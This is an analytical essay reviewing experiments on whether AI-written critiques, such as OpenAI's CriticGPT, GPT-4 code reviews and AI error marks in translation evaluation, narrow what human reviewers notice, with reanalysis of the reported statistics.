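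Yet contractors didn't clearly prefer the filtered critiques. On naturally occurring bugs, they preferred the teams' critiques to unaided people's in 60.4% of comparisons, and CriticGPT's unfiltered critiques to unaided people's in 62.8%. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so it's unclear whether human editing made the critiques better or worse overall. OpenAI's public announcement, *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), reported only the teams' result.

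The teams made more false claims than unaided people, so contractors must also have accepted some bugs that CriticGPT invented and that they would not have come up with themselves. OpenAI acknowledged that people sometimes make labeling mistakes after seeing such bugs.

### Why the list rarely grew

Attention narrowing would explain the pattern well. Contractors who see four comments already in the form may check those and consider the review done. But the same pattern would appear if the critic missed only bugs that were too hard for the contractors to find on their own.

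As with the summaries, totals alone don't show whether the list kept the contractor from noticing other bugs. If CriticGPT lists six bugs and the contractor accepts all six and adds none, that may be because they wouldn't have found any others anyway, or because the list kept them from noticing a seventh that they would have found alone.

A contractor who wrongly deletes one valid comment and adds one about a new bug also ends up with six, so equal comprehensiveness doesn't prove that people added nothing of value.

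McAleese and colleagues read the unaided contractors' critiques to see why they caught fewer bugs than the models. They blamed short reviews most, followed by a lack of domain knowledge, such as knowledge of particular Python libraries, and then the difficulty of some bugs. Missing knowledge and difficulty suggest that contractors who missed bugs when given a pre-filled critique would also have missed them working alone. The short reviews are harder to interpret. Contractors who stop after a few comments when the form is empty will probably also stop early when it already contains four, but the pre-filled comments have narrowed their review only if they would have reported some of the missing bugs alone.

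The natural bugs count against the idea that everything left over was too hard to find. A contractor had already found each of them without CriticGPT's help, so some people in the pool could clearly find them. Another contractor might not have, though, and the code could contain other severe bugs that nobody had recorded.

Comparing the same unflagged bugs with and without the list would settle this. The planted bugs would be ideal because each has a written description. But OpenAI didn't release this dataset, which comes from its ChatGPT training data, so outsiders can't do the analysis as they could for the 2022 study.

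McAleese and colleagues also ran a side experiment in which the critiques were mostly uninformative because they missed the bugs that mattered. Contractors saw two solutions to a difficult programming problem, one that passed its tests and one that failed, with a critique of each. They had 20 minutes to pick the correct solution and couldn't run the code. The critiques made no significant difference to how often they chose correctly. If useless critiques badly distracted people, accuracy should have dropped. This is only weak evidence against narrowing, though, because contractors were already struggling with the harder problems and couldn't have done much worse.

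### The same questions with and without help

More recent research on a related kind of help includes the comparison that OpenAI left out. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgments from 416 people on 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI agent's plan was safe. In one condition, a model split each question into parts, pre-filled the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the person. On a set of questions about cultural knowledge, it pre-filled 96% of the parts, so people mostly reviewed its answers instead of supplying their own.

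On questions the model got wrong when it answered alone, groups of three people were right 36.2% of the time without help and 21.8% with help. Help raised their accuracy by 11.5 points on questions the model got right. Overall accuracy rose slightly, from 62.5% to 64.5%, despite the loss on the questions where human judgment was most useful. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons are observational and don't establish that the help caused the drop. The people were also reviewing answers, not critiques.

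Another of their conditions suggests that failing to look beyond the list is only part of the problem. In this condition, people saw up to three candidate answers in random order. Sometimes the model's top answer was wrong but another listed answer was right, so people didn't have to search for it. Among those who chose a listed answer in these cases, only 11% picked the right one on a set of questions about AI deception, and 16% on a set about emotional conversations.

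An earlier and smaller experiment found no such harm. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) showed people a model's two most likely answers to the questions it was least confident about. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's own 37.7%. Similarly, in the CriticGPT study, people with help were roughly as comprehensive as the critic. The gain came mainly from questions where the model was right. Where it was wrong, accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which wasn't statistically significant.

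The choice of questions may explain the difference. Xu and colleagues used only 122 questions, all ones the model was unsure about, and its wrong answers may be less convincing when it is unsure. Shi and colleagues used a much larger set, which also included questions the model confidently got wrong. Their result agrees with *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), in which people who saw a model's evidence, reasoning and judgments did significantly worse than unaided people when the model was wrong.

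### Four comments or five

If evaluators mostly work through the list of criticisms they are given, whoever sets the list's length decides roughly how much they will examine. For CriticGPT, a single number in a search procedure sets that length.

The procedure forces the model to begin a critique by quoting a passage of the code, and generates four versions of what follows. A reward model, which OpenAI trained to predict how contractors would rate a critique, scores the four versions, and the procedure keeps the best two. It then forces each of these to quote another passage, again with four versions, and repeats this until it has completed four rounds. That yields 4 + 8 + 8 + 8 = 28 candidate critiques. The winner is the one with the highest value of

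reward score + *λ* × number of highlighted passages

where *λ* is a bonus for length. A larger *λ* favours critiques with more comments, which are more likely to include any given bug and also more likely to include a false one. McAleese and colleagues tried four values, which produced two, three, four and five highlighted passages on average, and used four as the standard setting.

OpenAI's researchers didn't base their choice of four on how well evaluators perform with it. They write that they don't know which balance would most improve annotators' performance, and that the ideal experiment, a separate round of data collection and training for each setting, would be too expensive. A shorter list might leave evaluators more time to search the rest of the code, or it might lead them to think there is little left to find.

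How OpenAI trained the critic also affects what the list leaves out. Before OpenAI added the search procedure, CriticGPT had learned to omit many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs. If contractors seldom add to the list, their critiques will tend to lack those types too. McAleese and colleagues raise a similar concern about their assumption that catching more bugs leads to better training data. They write that critics can remove some human biases but may introduce "new consistent biases" into the labels, which could make the trained model worse.

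OpenAI's later tools favour shorter lists. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe an AI code reviewer that deliberately misses somewhat more bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, because developers ignore noisy tools. They want comments that maximise

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

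This formula values each comment separately and omits how the list affects developers' own search for bugs. Suppose the reviewer holds back a comment that has a 40% chance of being right. Developers may still find that bug if they search as they would alone, but they probably won't if they have narrowed their attention to the listed comments. In that case, leaving the comment out does more harm than the formula implies.

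### Second looks at "flawless" answers

McAleese and colleagues also tried CriticGPT on answers from ChatGPT's training data that a contractor had rated flawless, most of which weren't code. When CriticGPT flagged a problem, another contractor reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor indicated that the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. In a separate replication without critiques, a second contractor rated "flawless" answers similarly poorly only 6% of the time.

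The 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT claimed to find a problem, and those were probably worse to begin with, so it doesn't show that critiques quadruple the number of bad answers people catch. Suppose CriticGPT flagged 25 of every 100 answers, including all 6 that a second contractor would mark down anyway. Then 6 of the 25 flagged answers, or 24%, would get a poor rating even if nobody saw a critique. If it flagged 50, this selection could explain poor ratings for at most 12% of them, and the critiques would have to account for the rest. McAleese and colleagues don't report how many answers CriticGPT flagged.

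The two groups also had somewhat different tasks, since one judged a specific complaint and the other rated the answer. A fairer test would show the same flagged answers to some contractors with the critique and to others without it, then have experts check whether the lower ratings were deserved.

In the other 76% of cases, contractors read a complaint about an answer but did not report a problem that substantially lowered its rating. They were evidently willing to disagree with the critic, which fits their frequent deletions in the code experiment.

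CriticGPT determined which answers people reviewed a second time, as well as what they saw during that review. McAleese and colleagues found that prioritising answers with highly scored critiques raised the chance of catching a problem and reduced invented problems. This uses contractors' time efficiently, but they would never review answers rated "flawless" whose problems the critic can't detect.

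### What AI companies have published since

In 2024 OpenAI was starting to build critics like CriticGPT into its labeling process. Since then, no AI company seems to have published newer counts of the comments that raters keep, delete, edit and add, or a test of whether using a critic makes raters more likely to miss the bugs it leaves out. Trębacz, who also worked on CriticGPT, wrote with colleagues in late 2025 that the earlier research had been designed for simpler tasks and "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice".

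The newer publications are about software developers. Trębacz and colleagues report that developers at OpenAI change their code after 52.7% of the AI reviewer's comments. They warn that teams could treat a review with no complaints as a guarantee of safety, although they have also seen fewer cases where merged code needed bug fixes. In the talk *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz reports that people have already started to rely on the AI review as their way of verifying code.

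Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a similar tool. The share of proposed code changes that got substantive review comments rose from 16% before Anthropic used it to 54% afterwards. According to ITPro's *Anthropic says ‘code review has become a bottleneck’*, the tool finds an average of 7.5 issues in changes of more than 1,000 lines and 0.5 in those under 50 lines.

Anthropic's engineers mark less than 1% of the tool's findings as incorrect. The tool may be that accurate, but developers may also let doubtful comments pass because refuting one takes so long. Trębacz recalled several occasions of dismissing a comment on familiar code as wrong, and discovering only after an hour of digging that the AI was right.

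## Code review with comments already on the page

Two university experiments with software developers come closer than OpenAI's studies to testing for attention narrowing, but the researchers drew opposite conclusions. In one, developers who started from an AI review mostly commented on lines it already covered, and they found no more of the planted flaws. In the other, developers who saw a colleague's comment about one bug found other kinds of bugs about as often as developers who saw no comment.

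### Three ways to start a review

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, had 29 developers review small programs, such as a stopwatch and a maze generator. The developers had programmed for 11 years on average, and all but one were working professionals. The six programs each had a Java and a Python version, ranging from 75 to 528 lines. The researchers planted 48 flaws across the 12 versions. Some were bugs, but most were problems that make code harder to maintain, such as duplicated code or documentation that doesn't match what the code does.

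Developers wrote 24 reviews in each of three conditions. In the unaided condition, they started with nothing. In another, they started with a review that GPT-4 had written in response to a one-line request. In the third, they started with a complete review, which named every planted flaw and stood in for a future tool that catches everything important. The researchers wrote the complete review, had ChatGPT rephrase it, and told the developers that it was automatically generated. Both kinds of pre-filled critique appeared in the developers' code editor.

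| | Unaided | GPT-4 review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems in the supplied review (mean) | – | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Supplied problems that developers kept (mean) | – | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Problems in the final review (mean) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Share of planted flaws found (median) | 50% | 50% | usually 100% |
| Distinct lines commented on, all reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Minutes per review, mean (median) | 42 (37) | 56 (42) | 57 (50) |
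| Confidence from 1 to 5 (mean) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

Developers kept 89% of GPT-4's points on average. Dividing the 7.1 points kept by the 8.8 supplied gives only 81%, probably because developers deleted a larger share of the longer lists.

GPT-4's review covered 42% of the planted flaws on average. Developers who started from it found 50%, the same share as developers who started without a review. Tufano and colleagues concluded that the AI review had biased the developers, who found barely any planted flaws beyond those it covered. They recommend using AI reviews only as a further check after a manual review.

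The additional problems in the GPT-4 condition were mostly minor. Two developers from outside the study rated severity from 1 (no need to fix before approving the code) to 3 (a showstopper). The planted flaws averaged 2.2, the other problems that unaided developers found averaged 1.8, and GPT-4's other points averaged 1.6. The two raters agreed only modestly, but they rarely differed by two points. In one comment that both rated as minor, GPT-4 called a method's logic sound and suggested adding comments to explain it. It missed a bug that made the number converter use base 8 for hexadecimal numbers, which need base 16.

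Reviewers took longer on average when they were given either kind of review, although the differences weren't statistically significant and the researchers had to discard 13 of the 72 timings as faulty. Even a correct comment takes time to read and check. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes a similar result from a randomized trial with Meta engineers. When Meta showed reviewers AI-written fixes based on their comments, reviews took longer because the reviewers felt responsible for checking the fixes too. Meta then collapsed the fixes in the reviewers' view.

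Confidence didn't differ significantly either. Developers with the complete review usually reported every planted flaw, yet they were barely more confident than unaided developers, who typically reported half. So reviewers' confidence is a poor indicator of how much they have missed.

### Fewer lines, or the same lines?

Tufano and colleagues base their claim about attention largely on where developers commented. Developers who started from GPT-4's review commented on 371 distinct lines, 23% fewer than the 484 that unaided developers commented on, even though they reported more problems.

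However, these totals combine all the reviews in a condition. The number of lines each review covered did not clearly differ between conditions, but developers with an AI review overlapped more in the code they covered.

That would happen even if the AI review had no effect on how people search. Suppose two developers each comment on 20 lines of a program. Working alone, they overlap on 4 lines and cover 36 in total. If both start from a list that covers 12 lines, keep all of it, and still comment on 20 lines each, they each add 8 lines and cover at most 28 in total.

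The overlap still matters to a team, because a second reviewer who starts from the same list adds less and is more likely to miss the same flaws as the first. But it isn't attention narrowing, which would require each reviewer to find fewer unflagged flaws.

### What developers added to the lists

Tufano and colleagues don't report how many problems developers found beyond the ones supplied, but their averages allow a rough estimate. Developers with GPT-4's review found about 4.7 others (11.8 − 7.1), and those with the complete review found about 5.6 (9.6 − 4.0). Unaided developers found 7.7.

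Those drops of 39% and 27% overstate any narrowing, because some of the missing problems were already on the list. This is easiest to check for the complete review, which listed every planted flaw and nothing else. A program had four planted flaws on average, and unaided developers typically found half of them, so about 2 of their 7.7 problems were planted flaws and about 5.7 were something else. Developers with the complete review added 5.6 problems, none of them planted flaws. That is almost the same as 5.7, so the complete review doesn't seem to have reduced how many other problems people found.

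The same explanation could work for GPT-4's review. The review would have to contain 3 of the 7.7 problems that an unaided developer reports, or 39%. It identified 42% of the planted flaws, so it may well have covered a similar share of the other problems.

The planted flaws look worse for the AI review. Rearranging the catch-rate formula gives the share of unflagged flaws that developers caught:

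*u* = (total − *r*·*a*) / (1 − *r*)

The total is 0.50 and critic recall *r* is 0.42. The acceptance rate *a* for planted flaws is unknown. If developers kept all the planted flaws that GPT-4 named, *u* is 0.08 / 0.58, or about 14%. If they kept 89%, as they did for GPT-4's points in general, *u* is about 22%. Both estimates are far below the 50% of planted flaws that unaided developers found.

As with the X-rays, though, the flaws that GPT-4 missed may also have been harder for people to find. Because the totals were equal, for every extra planted flaw that developers found thanks to GPT-4's list, they must have missed an unflagged one that they would otherwise have found. If there was no narrowing, unaided developers must have found at least 89% of the planted flaws that GPT-4 named and at most 22% of the ones it missed. A gap that large is possible, since GPT-4 presumably named the more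 obvious flaws, but some narrowing seems more likely than none.

The experiment is too small to show much more. In the researchers' statistical model, GPT-4's review had almost no effect on the odds of finding a planted flaw, but the standard error implies that it could have roughly halved or doubled them. If it doubled them, developers with the review would find about 66% of planted flaws, and *u* would be 50%, meaning no narrowing. These estimates also mix means with medians, because the researchers report some results only as one or the other. Tufano and colleagues warn that the study could be statistically underpowered and call for replications.

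They have released their data, so someone could count how often developers found the flaws that GPT-4 missed, with and without its review. The Python stopwatch program would be especially interesting, because GPT-4's review listed no problems although the program had four planted flaws.

The results may also depend on the model and the programs. Current models are much better than GPT-4 and would probably find many more of these flaws. For programs this small, the complete review, which Tufano and colleagues called "Utopian", may now be the more realistic condition. In larger projects, reviewers often need to know how a change affects code elsewhere, so an AI review could miss more flaws.

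### One comment from a colleague

Four years before Tufano's study, *Primers or Reminders?* (Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli, 2020) tested whether one reviewer's comment distracts the next reviewer. Most code review tools show earlier comments to everyone, whereas scientific journals usually have reviewers write their first reports independently. If earlier comments distract reviewers, programmers might do better to write their first reviews independently too.

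In the experiment, 85 developers reviewed a short Java code change online that contained three bugs, two of one type and one of another. About half of the developers, chosen at random, saw a previous reviewer's comment pointing out one of the two bugs of the same type. The others saw no comment. The researchers counted how many developers in each group found the two bugs that the comment didn't mention. They expected the comment to make developers more likely to find the other bug of the same type and less likely to find the bug of a different type.

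The comment on one of the two code changes was about a missing value that would crash the program when another part of the code passed it in. Reviewers rarely check for this because they expect the other part of the code to prevent it. The comment on the other change was about a corner case, an unusual input for which the code returns the wrong answer. Reviewers normally look for corner cases.

| Bug that the comment didn't mention | Saw the comment | Saw no comment |
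|---|---|---|
| Comment on a missing value: second bug of that type | 13 of 21 (62%) | 2 of 17 (12%) |
| Comment on a missing value: bug of the other type | 14 of 21 (67%) | 14 of 17 (82%) |
| Comment on a corner case: second bug of that type | 10 of 22 (45%) | 8 of 25 (32%) |
| Comment on a corner case: bug of the other type | 13 of 22 (59%) | 16 of 25 (64%) |

Only the difference in the top row is statistically significant, and it is very large. Developers who had read about one missing value looked for others, while most of the other developers never considered that values might be missing. Spadini and colleagues therefore describe existing comments as reminders of bugs that reviewers would otherwise overlook. They saw no reason to hide comments from later reviewers.

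A critique can thus help people find flaws that it doesn't name, which is the opposite of narrowing. The formula for the total has no separate term for this effect, which would show up as a higher *u* for flaws that resemble the flagged ones. An experiment that reports only the average *u* could miss it.

The evidence that comments do no harm is weaker. In both code changes, developers who saw a comment found the other type of bug less often. Across both changes, 27 of 43 developers (63%) found it with a comment and 30 of 42 (71%) without. With so few people, the true effect could be anywhere from a loss of about 28 percentage points to a gain of about 11. Spadini and colleagues argue that even a much larger study with the same proportions would find a negligible effect. That is fair for the corner-case comment, where the difference was 5 points, but not for the missing-value comment, where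 it was 16.

Even at face value, the losses were smaller than the gains. In the code change with the missing-value comment, developers who saw the comment found an average of 1.3 of the two bugs it didn't mention, while developers who didn't see it found 0.9.

The developers weren't unusually resistant to suggestion either. In a separate test, the researchers flashed 40 words containing the letter T on a screen, each for less than a fifth of a second. They then asked whether more English words contain T or some other letter. About 70% of the developers leaned towards T, as expected.

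Developers' own accounts of how much the comment influenced them were a poor guide to its effect. Half of those who found the second corner-case bug after reading the comment said it had influenced them extremely, yet their group didn't find significantly more of these bugs. Some developers who missed a bug blamed the tests that came with the code, which they had assumed covered every corner case. The tests worked like a critique with no complaints, because they made it seem that someone had already checked the code.

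### Do the two experiments really disagree?

The two experiments conflict mainly in how the researchers interpret them. Tufano and colleagues compared total detection and the lines that developers commented on. Spadini and colleagues compared how often two randomly assigned groups found the same unflagged bugs, which is a much better test of whether existing comments narrow what reviewers notice. Both results are compatible with anything from substantial narrowing to none.

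The two cases may still differ. A reviewer who sees one comment from a colleague has no reason to think the review is finished. GPT-4's list averaged nearly nine points, looked finished, and was already in the developer's draft. Someone who keeps seven of those points has a respectable review before finding any problems themselves. But the complete review was also in the draft, and the people who used it seem to have added about as many other problems as unaided developers found. If length matters, people may be more willing to keep looking after four serious points than after nine mostly minor ones, but this is a guess because neither experiment varied the number of comments.

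The instructions may matter too. Spadini and colleagues told developers to report only bugs and to ignore style and maintainability. In Tufano's experiment, developers could report any problem, so GPT-4's list could influence what they thought was worth reporting as well as where they looked. A developer who reads several remarks about missing documentation may start writing similar ones.

Whether the comments came from an AI or a colleague is a less convincing explanation. In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026), 385 participants reviewed code with a suggested revision labelled as coming from a person or an AI. Some of the revisions were wrong. The label had no statistically supported effect on whether people accepted them. *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (2026) reports a similar result for the code itself,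 where the author's seniority biased reviewers but disclosing AI use did not. Neither experiment tested how hard people search for unflagged bugs, and people might trust an AI's list to be complete without trusting each suggestion more.

In the 385-person experiment, people accepted more wrong revisions when the code was complex. The programs in Tufano's and Spadini's experiments were small enough for a stranger to understand in one sitting, so reviewers in real projects may depend more on comments.

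Neither Tufano nor Spadini asked for an overall score, so their experiments can't show whether verdicts are anchored. Other research on code suggests that they are. *The Mind Is a Powerful Place* (2020) showed participants a made-up measure of how easy the code was to understand. According to a follow-up experiment, *Anchoring Code Understandability Evaluations Through Task Descriptions* (2022), that number significantly anchored participants' own ratings. This evidence is fairly clean because the number was invented. But the number came without a list of problems, and people may rate how understandable code is more loosely than they decide whether to approve it.

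### Where reviewers look

Eye tracking can show where reviewers looked but found nothing to comment on, which their comments alone can't show. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) recorded the eye movements of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four Python files. People had written all of the code, but the researchers labelled some segments as AI-generated. Each segment carried the label for some participants and not for others, so the code was the same with and without the label.

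Participants looked at labelled segments for longer. The label added about 5 seconds to a six-line segment that normally took about 15 seconds, and about 15 seconds, or 60%, to a more complex 25-line segment. It made little difference for very short or simple code.

The extra time didn't change how people read. Khojah and colleagues also measured how far participants' eyes jumped between resting points. Short jumps suggest line-by-line reading, while long ones suggest skimming. The jumps were about equally long with and without the label, even though many participants said they had read the labelled code more thoroughly.

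The label had a similar effect to a critique that points to a passage without saying what's wrong with it. But the editor also highlighted the labelled segments, so the colour may have attracted some of the attention. Khojah and colleagues report looking times only for the segments they had chosen in advance, so it is unclear whether reviewers spent less time on the rest of the file, as we would expect from narrowing.

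They didn't measure how many bugs people found either. Looking longer may help, since Khojah and colleagues cite a study in which people who looked at buggy code for longer found more bugs. In *Developer Behaviors in Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code* (2024), researchers told half of 28 developers that the code they were checking was AI-generated. Those developers performed better than the others but had a higher workload.

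Each label also included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and this steered some people more specifically. Of the 14 participants who used the prompt, seven treated it as documentation, five treated it as a requirement and two did both. Those who treated it as a requirement kept checking the code against it. That is sensible, but it can't reveal a problem that the prompt overlooks. Checking code against a list of comments has the same limitation.

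The order of files in a code change also affects what reviewers notice, even without comments or labels. *First Come First Served* (2022) reported an experiment with 106 participants, who were more likely to find a bug if its file came first. This suggests that unaided reviewers don't search evenly, and a critique that sends them to a neglected file could widen their search.

*Test Code Review in the Era of GitHub Actions* (2026) examined six open-source projects and found that, after they adopted a service for running checks automatically, reviewers' attention shifted from the test code towards the code that users run. Reviewers may have relied on the service for what it already covered, whereas Tufano's developers stayed with the lines that the AI had flagged. The difference may be that reviewers can treat the result of an automated check as settled but have to assess a review comment themselves.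 However, the study was not a controlled experiment, and other changes in the projects could have contributed to the shift.

### AI comments in everyday review

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed 2,590 developers and found that 93% had seen an AI review bot comment on changes they were reviewing. Some deliberately let AI direct their attention, with a quarter of respondents using it to decide which changes to concentrate on and 15% using it to prioritise among comments.

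Good recent experiments are scarce. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (October 2026) still cited Tufano's 2024 experiment for how AI reviews affect reviewers' attention. A newer experiment, *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026), compares three conditions: AI comments plus highlighted code, AI comments alone, and only a recommendation to accept or reject. This design can show what the comments add to a recommendation, but not how much AI narrows what reviewers notice, because even the control condition includes the AI's recommendation.

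In real projects, people reject many AI comments. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that developers adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions made by AI agents and 56.5% of those made by people. Tufano's developers kept 89%, but they were making a different decision. They only had to leave a comment in a review, whereas adopting a suggestion means changing the code and accepting the consequences.

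The same records suggest what reviewers might neglect if they do focus on the kinds of issues the AI raises. More than 95% of the AI agents' comments were about improving code or detecting defects. Human reviewers also asked questions to understand the code, discussed testing and shared knowledge with colleagues. An experiment that counts only flaws would not show whether reviewers had stopped doing these other things.

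AI comments also take up time that reviewers could spend looking for problems themselves. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) found that open-source maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, handled about 14% more comments per proposed change and about 10% more changes after their projects adopted GitHub's AI reviewer. Developers may still like having the comments early. In a field experiment at the Swedish company WirelessCar, reported in *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025), developers generally preferred an AI review at the start to an assistant they could question when they wanted, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was.

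*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed one company in which the share of code changes with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. The remaining human reviews were also thinner. Yet the researchers found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. For example, after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature. That is somewhat reassuring, but the comparison only covers problems that someone noticed, and it only counts fixes within two weeks. A flaw that both the AI and the human reviewer missed could easily take longer to surface.

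## Translation evaluation with errors marked in advance

In translation evaluation, unlike in the code review experiments, the same people often report errors and give an overall score.

Researchers who compare translation systems hire professional translators or other bilingual speakers to read a source text next to its translation, one segment (a sentence or short paragraph) at a time. The annotators highlight each error and label it minor, such as an awkward phrase, or major, such as a changed meaning. Under a detailed protocol called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), they also choose a category for each error. A formula then calculates the score, typically by subtracting 5 points for each major error and 1 for each minor one. In *Error Span Annotation* (ESA), Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) proposed a simpler protocol. Annotators skip the categories and score each segment themselves,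 from 0 (no meaning preserved) to 100 (perfect).

*AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan, 2024) adds an AI critic to ESA. GPT-4 reads the source and the translation and lists suspected errors, which software highlights in the annotator's form. The annotator can delete marks, change their severity or add new ones, and then gives a score without seeing one from the AI. The critic leans towards marking too much because Zouhar and colleagues expected deleting a false mark to be quicker than scanning a whole translation for a missed error.

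### Three times as many marks

The experiment used 13 German translations of the same 207 English segments, 12 by machines and one by a person. The data came from the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which compares translation systems every year. Zouhar and colleagues hired 21 professional translators to work with the AI's error marks and compared them with an unaided group from the earlier ESA study. That study also had a second unaided group, which complicates the comparison.

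| | Unaided, first group | Unaided, second group | With AI marks | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked errors per segment | 0.45 | 1.00 | 1.63 | 1.51 |
| Share of marks that were major | 37% | 32% | 46% | 45% |
| Mean score | 81.8 | 84.5 | 76.7 | – |

Annotators who were given AI error marks finished with more than three times as many marked errors as the first unaided group, and their mean score was 5.1 points lower. Zouhar and colleagues suggest that the marks may have primed annotators by highlighting a translation's faults. Summary ratings fell similarly when OpenAI's evaluators saw critiques.

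But the groups consisted of different people, who were not randomly assigned. The first unaided group was eight bilingual speakers, and the second was ten translators from another supplier. The second group marked more than twice as many errors as the first and still gave higher scores. If the translators are the fairer comparison, the AI marks led evaluators to mark only 63% more errors, but lowered the score by 7.8 points.

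As with the summaries, the drop could be a correction, an overreaction or both. WMT's own MQM professionals marked 3.37 errors per segment in these translations. By that standard, every group in the table missed many errors, and the unaided groups missed the most.

### Gibberish that the AI left unmarked

Zouhar and colleagues also ran the most direct test so far of whether people notice a flaw that an AI critique leaves out. They replaced part of a translation with random words and made sure the AI's marks didn't cover them. In their example, "He postponed the meeting again yesterday" became "He postponed the meeting squirrels are never". The AI's correct mark on "He", which should have been "They", stayed in place, but "squirrels are never" had no mark. Each annotator saw both the original and the garbled translation, in shuffled order.

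| | Unaided | With AI marks |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator marked the garbled passage | 56% | 71% |
| Garbled version got the lower score | 86% | 76% |
| Mean score of the original | 79.5 | 75.8 |
| Mean score of the garbled version | 52.6 | 52.6 |

In the first row, annotators with AI marks reported the unflagged flaw more often than unaided annotators did, which is the opposite of attention narrowing. They can't have been reading only the highlighted passages.

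However, an ESA annotator can notice gibberish and give a low score without marking it. Unaided annotators must have done this fairly often. If everyone who marked the passage gave the garbled version a lower score, and half of the others did so by chance, the garbled version would have scored lower in 78% of unaided cases. It actually scored lower in 86%. MQM professionals, who can lower a score only by marking errors, marked 76% of the garbled passages without AI help. So the AI marks may have changed how often people marked the gibberish rather than how often they noticed it. People may find it more natural to add a mark when the form already contains some.

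Annotators who had the AI's marks scored the garbled version at least as high as the intact one in 24% of cases, compared with 14% for annotators without them. The AI's marks were the same on both versions, so anyone who scored mainly by the marks would have given both about the same score. Some of these annotators probably never noticed the gibberish, which would be narrowing after all. Others may have marked it but still based their score on the other marks. The published totals don't show how annotators who marked the gibberish scored the garbled version, so they can't be used to separate these two explanations.

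On average, though, the gibberish still lowered a translation's score by 23 points with AI marks, compared with 27 without. The garbled versions had the same mean score in both conditions, so the whole difference came from the originals, which scored lower with AI marks.

The test can show only a limited amount because the error was so obvious. A German reader can spot random words in the middle of a sentence without looking at the English source. Most serious translation errors, such as a wrong number or a missing "not", read well, and annotators will catch them only by comparing the translation with the source. Annotators could skip that comparison wherever the AI had marked nothing and still pass this test easily. The first unaided group also had only eight people, so one or two careless annotators could shift the unaided percentages by several points.

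Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) planted subtler errors in a related experiment, *QE4PE*. Professional translators corrected machine translations, some with suspected errors highlighted and some without. The researchers planted 13 critical errors, for example by negating a statement or changing a number. The highlights covered most of these, so the planted errors mainly test whether translators act on a flagged flaw.

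### After the AI's mistake

Zouhar and colleagues also found that annotators accepted 84% of the AI's marks in the document before a garbled one and 73% in the document after it. They call this a slight decrease in trust and take it as a sign that annotators are sensitive to the AI's mistakes.

This sensitivity is odd because the AI's mistake was leaving an error unmarked, and deleting more of its marks doesn't make up for that. Searching harder for unmarked errors would be more useful, but Zouhar and colleagues don't report whether annotators did so. Annotators may have deleted more marks because they trusted the AI less in general, or because an awkward phrase seemed too trivial to mark after a sentence about squirrels.

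The checks, which made up 12 of every 100 segments, may also have made the annotators more careful than usual. Zouhar and colleagues found that annotators edited the marks as much at the end of the task as at the beginning, and concluded that the annotators hadn't gradually started accepting everything. But these annotators kept seeing obvious omissions by the AI, and its omissions in ordinary work would be much harder to spot.

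### Segments that the AI left clean

GPT-4 marked no errors in 24% of the segments, and annotators added none to 88% of those. Zouhar and colleagues think this confirms that the critic has high recall. They suggest excluding segments that GPT-4 leaves unmarked from evaluations, which would save almost a quarter of the budget and reverse the order of only one pair of translation systems.

But the annotators rarely added errors to any segment. They added none to about 78% of all segments, including 81% of those with one AI mark and 65% of those with four. People who add so few errors will leave most segments without AI marks unchanged, whether or not the AI has missed something. The stable ranking doesn't show whether the AI missed errors either, since missed errors won't change the order of the systems if all the systems make them about equally often.

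A critic's recall also depends on who marked the errors it is measured against. Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026), in *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, had 13 expert translators annotate English–Russian translations from WMT's 2024 campaign with no time pressure. The experts took a median of 6.3 minutes per segment, while WMT's annotators had taken 34 seconds. The experts found 4.66 errors per segment, and WMT's annotators had found 0.65. A version of Zouhar's critic that uses the newer GPT-4o covered 85% of the errors that WMT's annotators had marked but only 44% of those that the experts found. Annotators who work as fast as WMT's will therefore think this critic misses very few errors.

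If the critic's recall on the German translations was close to 44%, some of the segments it left unmarked contained errors. That figure may well not apply here, because the language, the translation systems and the critic's underlying model all differed. People also have trouble agreeing on which translations are free of errors. In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026), two rounds of human annotation agreed only moderately on this, at 0.47 on a scale from 0 to 1. The four language models agreed with the human annotations at between 0.05 and 0.37.

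For the German data, WMT's MQM professionals annotated the same translations without AI marks, so one could check this by counting the errors they found in the segments where GPT-4 marked none. Zouhar and colleagues released their data but don't report this count.

### What agreement can show

Zouhar and colleagues ran the AI-assisted evaluation twice with different annotators, to see whether both groups would give similar scores. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.533, compared with 0.376 for unaided annotators. The researchers interpret the higher correlation as a sign of better annotation.

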